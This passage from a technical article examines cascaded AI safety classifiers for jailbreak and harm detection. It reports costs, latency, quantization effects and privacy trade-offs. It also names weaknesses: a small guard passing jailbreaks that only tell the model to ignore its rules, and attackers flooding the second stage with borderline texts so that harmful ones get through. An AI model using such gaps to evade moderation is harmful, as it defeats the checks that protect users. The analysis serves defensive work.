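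F1 scores on this test can be misleading because 97% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would score 98.5. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the pipeline. Mamba still distinguished attacks from harmless prompts much better than LightGBM did.

#### Savings and delay

The pipeline's advantage is that it costs less than running Mamba on every prompt. Based on cloud rental prices, a million prompts cost an estimated $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with Mamba. The pipeline escalates 20.3% of unfamiliar prompts to Mamba, so the cost formula gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15 per million. Majhi and colleagues estimate $3.58, apparently because they leave out LightGBM's cost on the escalated prompts.

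The pipeline was slower than Mamba alone, which took 24 milliseconds per prompt on a data-center graphics card. The pipeline averaged 33 milliseconds on familiar prompts and 43 on unfamiliar ones. It would be faster than Mamba on a computer without a graphics card, where Mamba took 1.7 seconds per prompt.

#### A margin in the wrong place

The range of scores that counts as uncertain has to suit the classifier. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side raised the pipeline's F1 on unfamiliar prompts from 47.8 to 57.3 and hardly changed it on the other two sets. On a separate test of toxic comments, the same 0.15 margin sent 99.5% of the texts to the larger model.

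Only 8% of those comments were toxic, and LightGBM's best threshold for them was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30, which includes almost all harmless comments. Mamba was also less accurate than LightGBM on this task (66% compared with 88%). A developer can avoid both problems by setting the margin according to the share of real traffic it escalates, and by testing the second model on the texts it would receive.

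The two stages also need to apply the same policy. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 classified nearly all the jailbreak prompts in this study as safe, because its categories cover harmful content and many jailbreaks contain only an instruction to ignore the rules. If it were the first stage for detecting jailbreaks, a larger model would have almost no chance to correct its mistakes.

### From a quantized classifier to its full-precision version

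Quantization mostly flips verdicts that were close to the threshold, so distance from the threshold is a good signal for finding them. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) sent the cases nearest the threshold from 4-bit classifiers to the full-precision originals. They tested two image classifiers and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 text model, each fine-tuned for many separate tasks.

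| Share sent to full precision | Lost accuracy recovered | Cost relative to full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62–76% | 32% |
| 25% | 85–93% | 47% |
| 50% | 97–99% | 72% |

When 25% of texts were passed to the larger model, the text model recovered 88%. The developer can set the threshold without labelled data by running the quantized model on a sample of texts and picking the margin that a quarter of them fall below.

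Zhou and colleagues calculated the 47% instead of measuring it. They assumed that the quantized version runs 4.5 times as fast as the full-precision one, a speedup reported for GPTQ. It would then take 22% of the full-precision running time, and escalating a quarter of the texts would add 25%. The saving depends heavily on that speedup. If the quantized version were only twice as fast, the cascade would take 75% of the full-precision time. In *MobileGrail*, going from 8 to 4 bits made a guard on a phone only 1.3 times as fast. With that speedup, escalating a quarter of the texts would take slightly longer than running the more precise version on every text.

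The recovery figures also come from favorable cases. They cover only tasks where quantization had lowered accuracy by at least half a point, and the team used plain rounding with one scale per row of weights, which does more damage than rounding in small groups. None of the models was a guard model, although one of the eleven text tasks was recognizing toxic comments.

The same paper describes a way to limit how many flips go unnoticed. For a guard with two verdicts, the developer would run both versions on a sample of unlabelled texts and record how far quantization moved the gap between the two scores. They would then set a threshold larger than about 99% of these movements, and the software would accept a quantized verdict only when the gap between its scores is at least that large. As long as new texts resemble the sample, the software would accept a changed verdict for at most about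 1% of all texts. For one of the image classifiers, this rule accepted 68% of inputs, and only 0.1% of those had changed.

This cascade, from a 4-bit guard to its 16-bit original, can only restore the original's verdicts, including its errors. It also needs memory for both versions. A guard with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 GB at 4 bits and 8 GB at 16 bits, so the pair would fit on a 12 GB card. A developer could replace the 16-bit version with a 12-billion-parameter guard at 4 bits (6 GB), which might also correct errors that the smaller guard makes at full precision. An 8-bit copy of the small guard would need only 4 GB as the second stage, and 8-bit versions change few of the original's verdicts.

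### Two sizes of the same guard

Some developers release a small and a larger guard model intended for use as a cascade. Astroware AI's HaloGuard 1.0 has versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, which together would take up about 2.4 GB at 4 bits. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes running the small version on every prompt and sending borderline cases to the larger one. It also suggests different rules for different harms, such as immediately blocking a clear request for a cyberattack but escalating an uncertain question about medical or legal advice.

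The report tests the two versions separately and gives no results for the combination. The larger version's average F1 on seven sets of prompts is only about a point higher, 92.1 compared with 90.9. The report gives two different sets of error rates for the larger version, so it is unclear how many misses it would correct. In one set, its miss rate is 7.7%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller version. In the other, its miss rate is 9.6%, but its false-alarm rate is 3.5%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller version. If the second set is correct, the larger version would mainly help by reducing false alarms.

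Both versions also wrongly flag most harmless prompts in Indic languages, and escalation wouldn't fix this. The false-alarm rate was 69% for the small version and 61% for the larger one. Sending every flagged prompt in these languages to the larger version would escalate most of the traffic and still block most harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to both versions having too little training data in these languages.

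A cascade can help more in model families such as Llama Guard 3, whose larger version did much better than the smaller one in the *TRACE* tests.

### A probe as the first stage

The first stage can also be a probe on the activations of the chatbot it protects, rather than a separate language model. The chatbot computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute, and the average compute in the opening example would fall from 2.6 to about 1.6. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Gemini, found that pairing them with a prompted language model gave high accuracy with little compute. Someone who runs an open chatbot at home can do the same, since its activations are accessible. But updating or quantizing the chatbot changes its activations, and Shire and Kim found that an update can sharply raise a probe's false-alarm rate. In a cascade, those extra flags would all go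 to the larger model until the developer reset the threshold.

### Delay, floods and privacy

#### Uneven delay

Processing time can vary widely between texts, which an average doesn't show. If the small model takes 0.2 seconds, the larger one takes 1.6, and 20% of texts go to both, then 80% of users wait 0.2 seconds and 20% wait 1.8. People who ask about sensitive but harmless subjects will often have the longer wait. It is longer again if the computer has to load the larger model first.

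#### Too many escalated texts

The share of texts escalated depends on the traffic as well as the threshold. In the processor-based pipeline, it rose from 1.9% on familiar prompts to 20.3% on unfamiliar ones, which increased the second stage's workload about tenfold. An attacker could deliberately overload the second stage by sending many borderline texts, so developers need a rule for handling texts that exceed its capacity. Passing them unchecked could let the attacker's harmful texts through. A safer rule is to delay the excess texts or apply a single threshold to the small model's scores.

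A large number of escalated messages is even harder to handle if a person has to review them. In the last row of the table on miss limits, about 20,200 of 100,000 messages would need review, and only about 550 of those 20,200 would be harmful.

Low escalation can be a bad sign too, since a new attack that the small model confidently passes doesn't raise the share of texts escalated. To detect such attacks, a developer can also send the larger model a random 1% of the confidently passed texts. At the prices in the first example, this adds less than 0.1 to the average cost. This check finds few misses when harm is rare, but a sudden rise in misses would show that the first stage no longer suits the traffic.

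#### A remote second stage

If the larger model runs on a remote server, the cascade gives up some of the privacy that a local classifier provides. The messages that leave the device are also more likely than average to be sensitive, because questions about drugs, self-harm or sex are often borderline. Even a low escalation rate affects most users over time. If each message has an independent 2% chance of being escalated, 87% of people who write 100 messages will have at least one sent to the server.

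Sending a disguised version of the text is not yet a good substitute. Faulkner and colleagues removed personal details, reduced each text's embedding to a string of ones and zeros and added random noise. When at most 10% of accepted verdicts could be wrong, a checker given only these strings could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards'. A larger model on the user's home computer avoids the problem, as long as the phone can reach it.

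#### Working offline

Without a connection, a phone that relies on a remote second stage has to classify the uncertain cases itself. In the last row of the table on miss limits, blocking all of these cases would stop about 20% of harmless messages, and passing them all would miss about 56% of harmful ones. The same small classifier with a single threshold would flag 5% of harmless messages and miss 10% of harmful ones. A developer should therefore set and test a separate threshold for offline use. The phone can also save the uncertain texts and check them once it reconnects, which works for reviewing stored posts but comes too late for an answer the user has already read.
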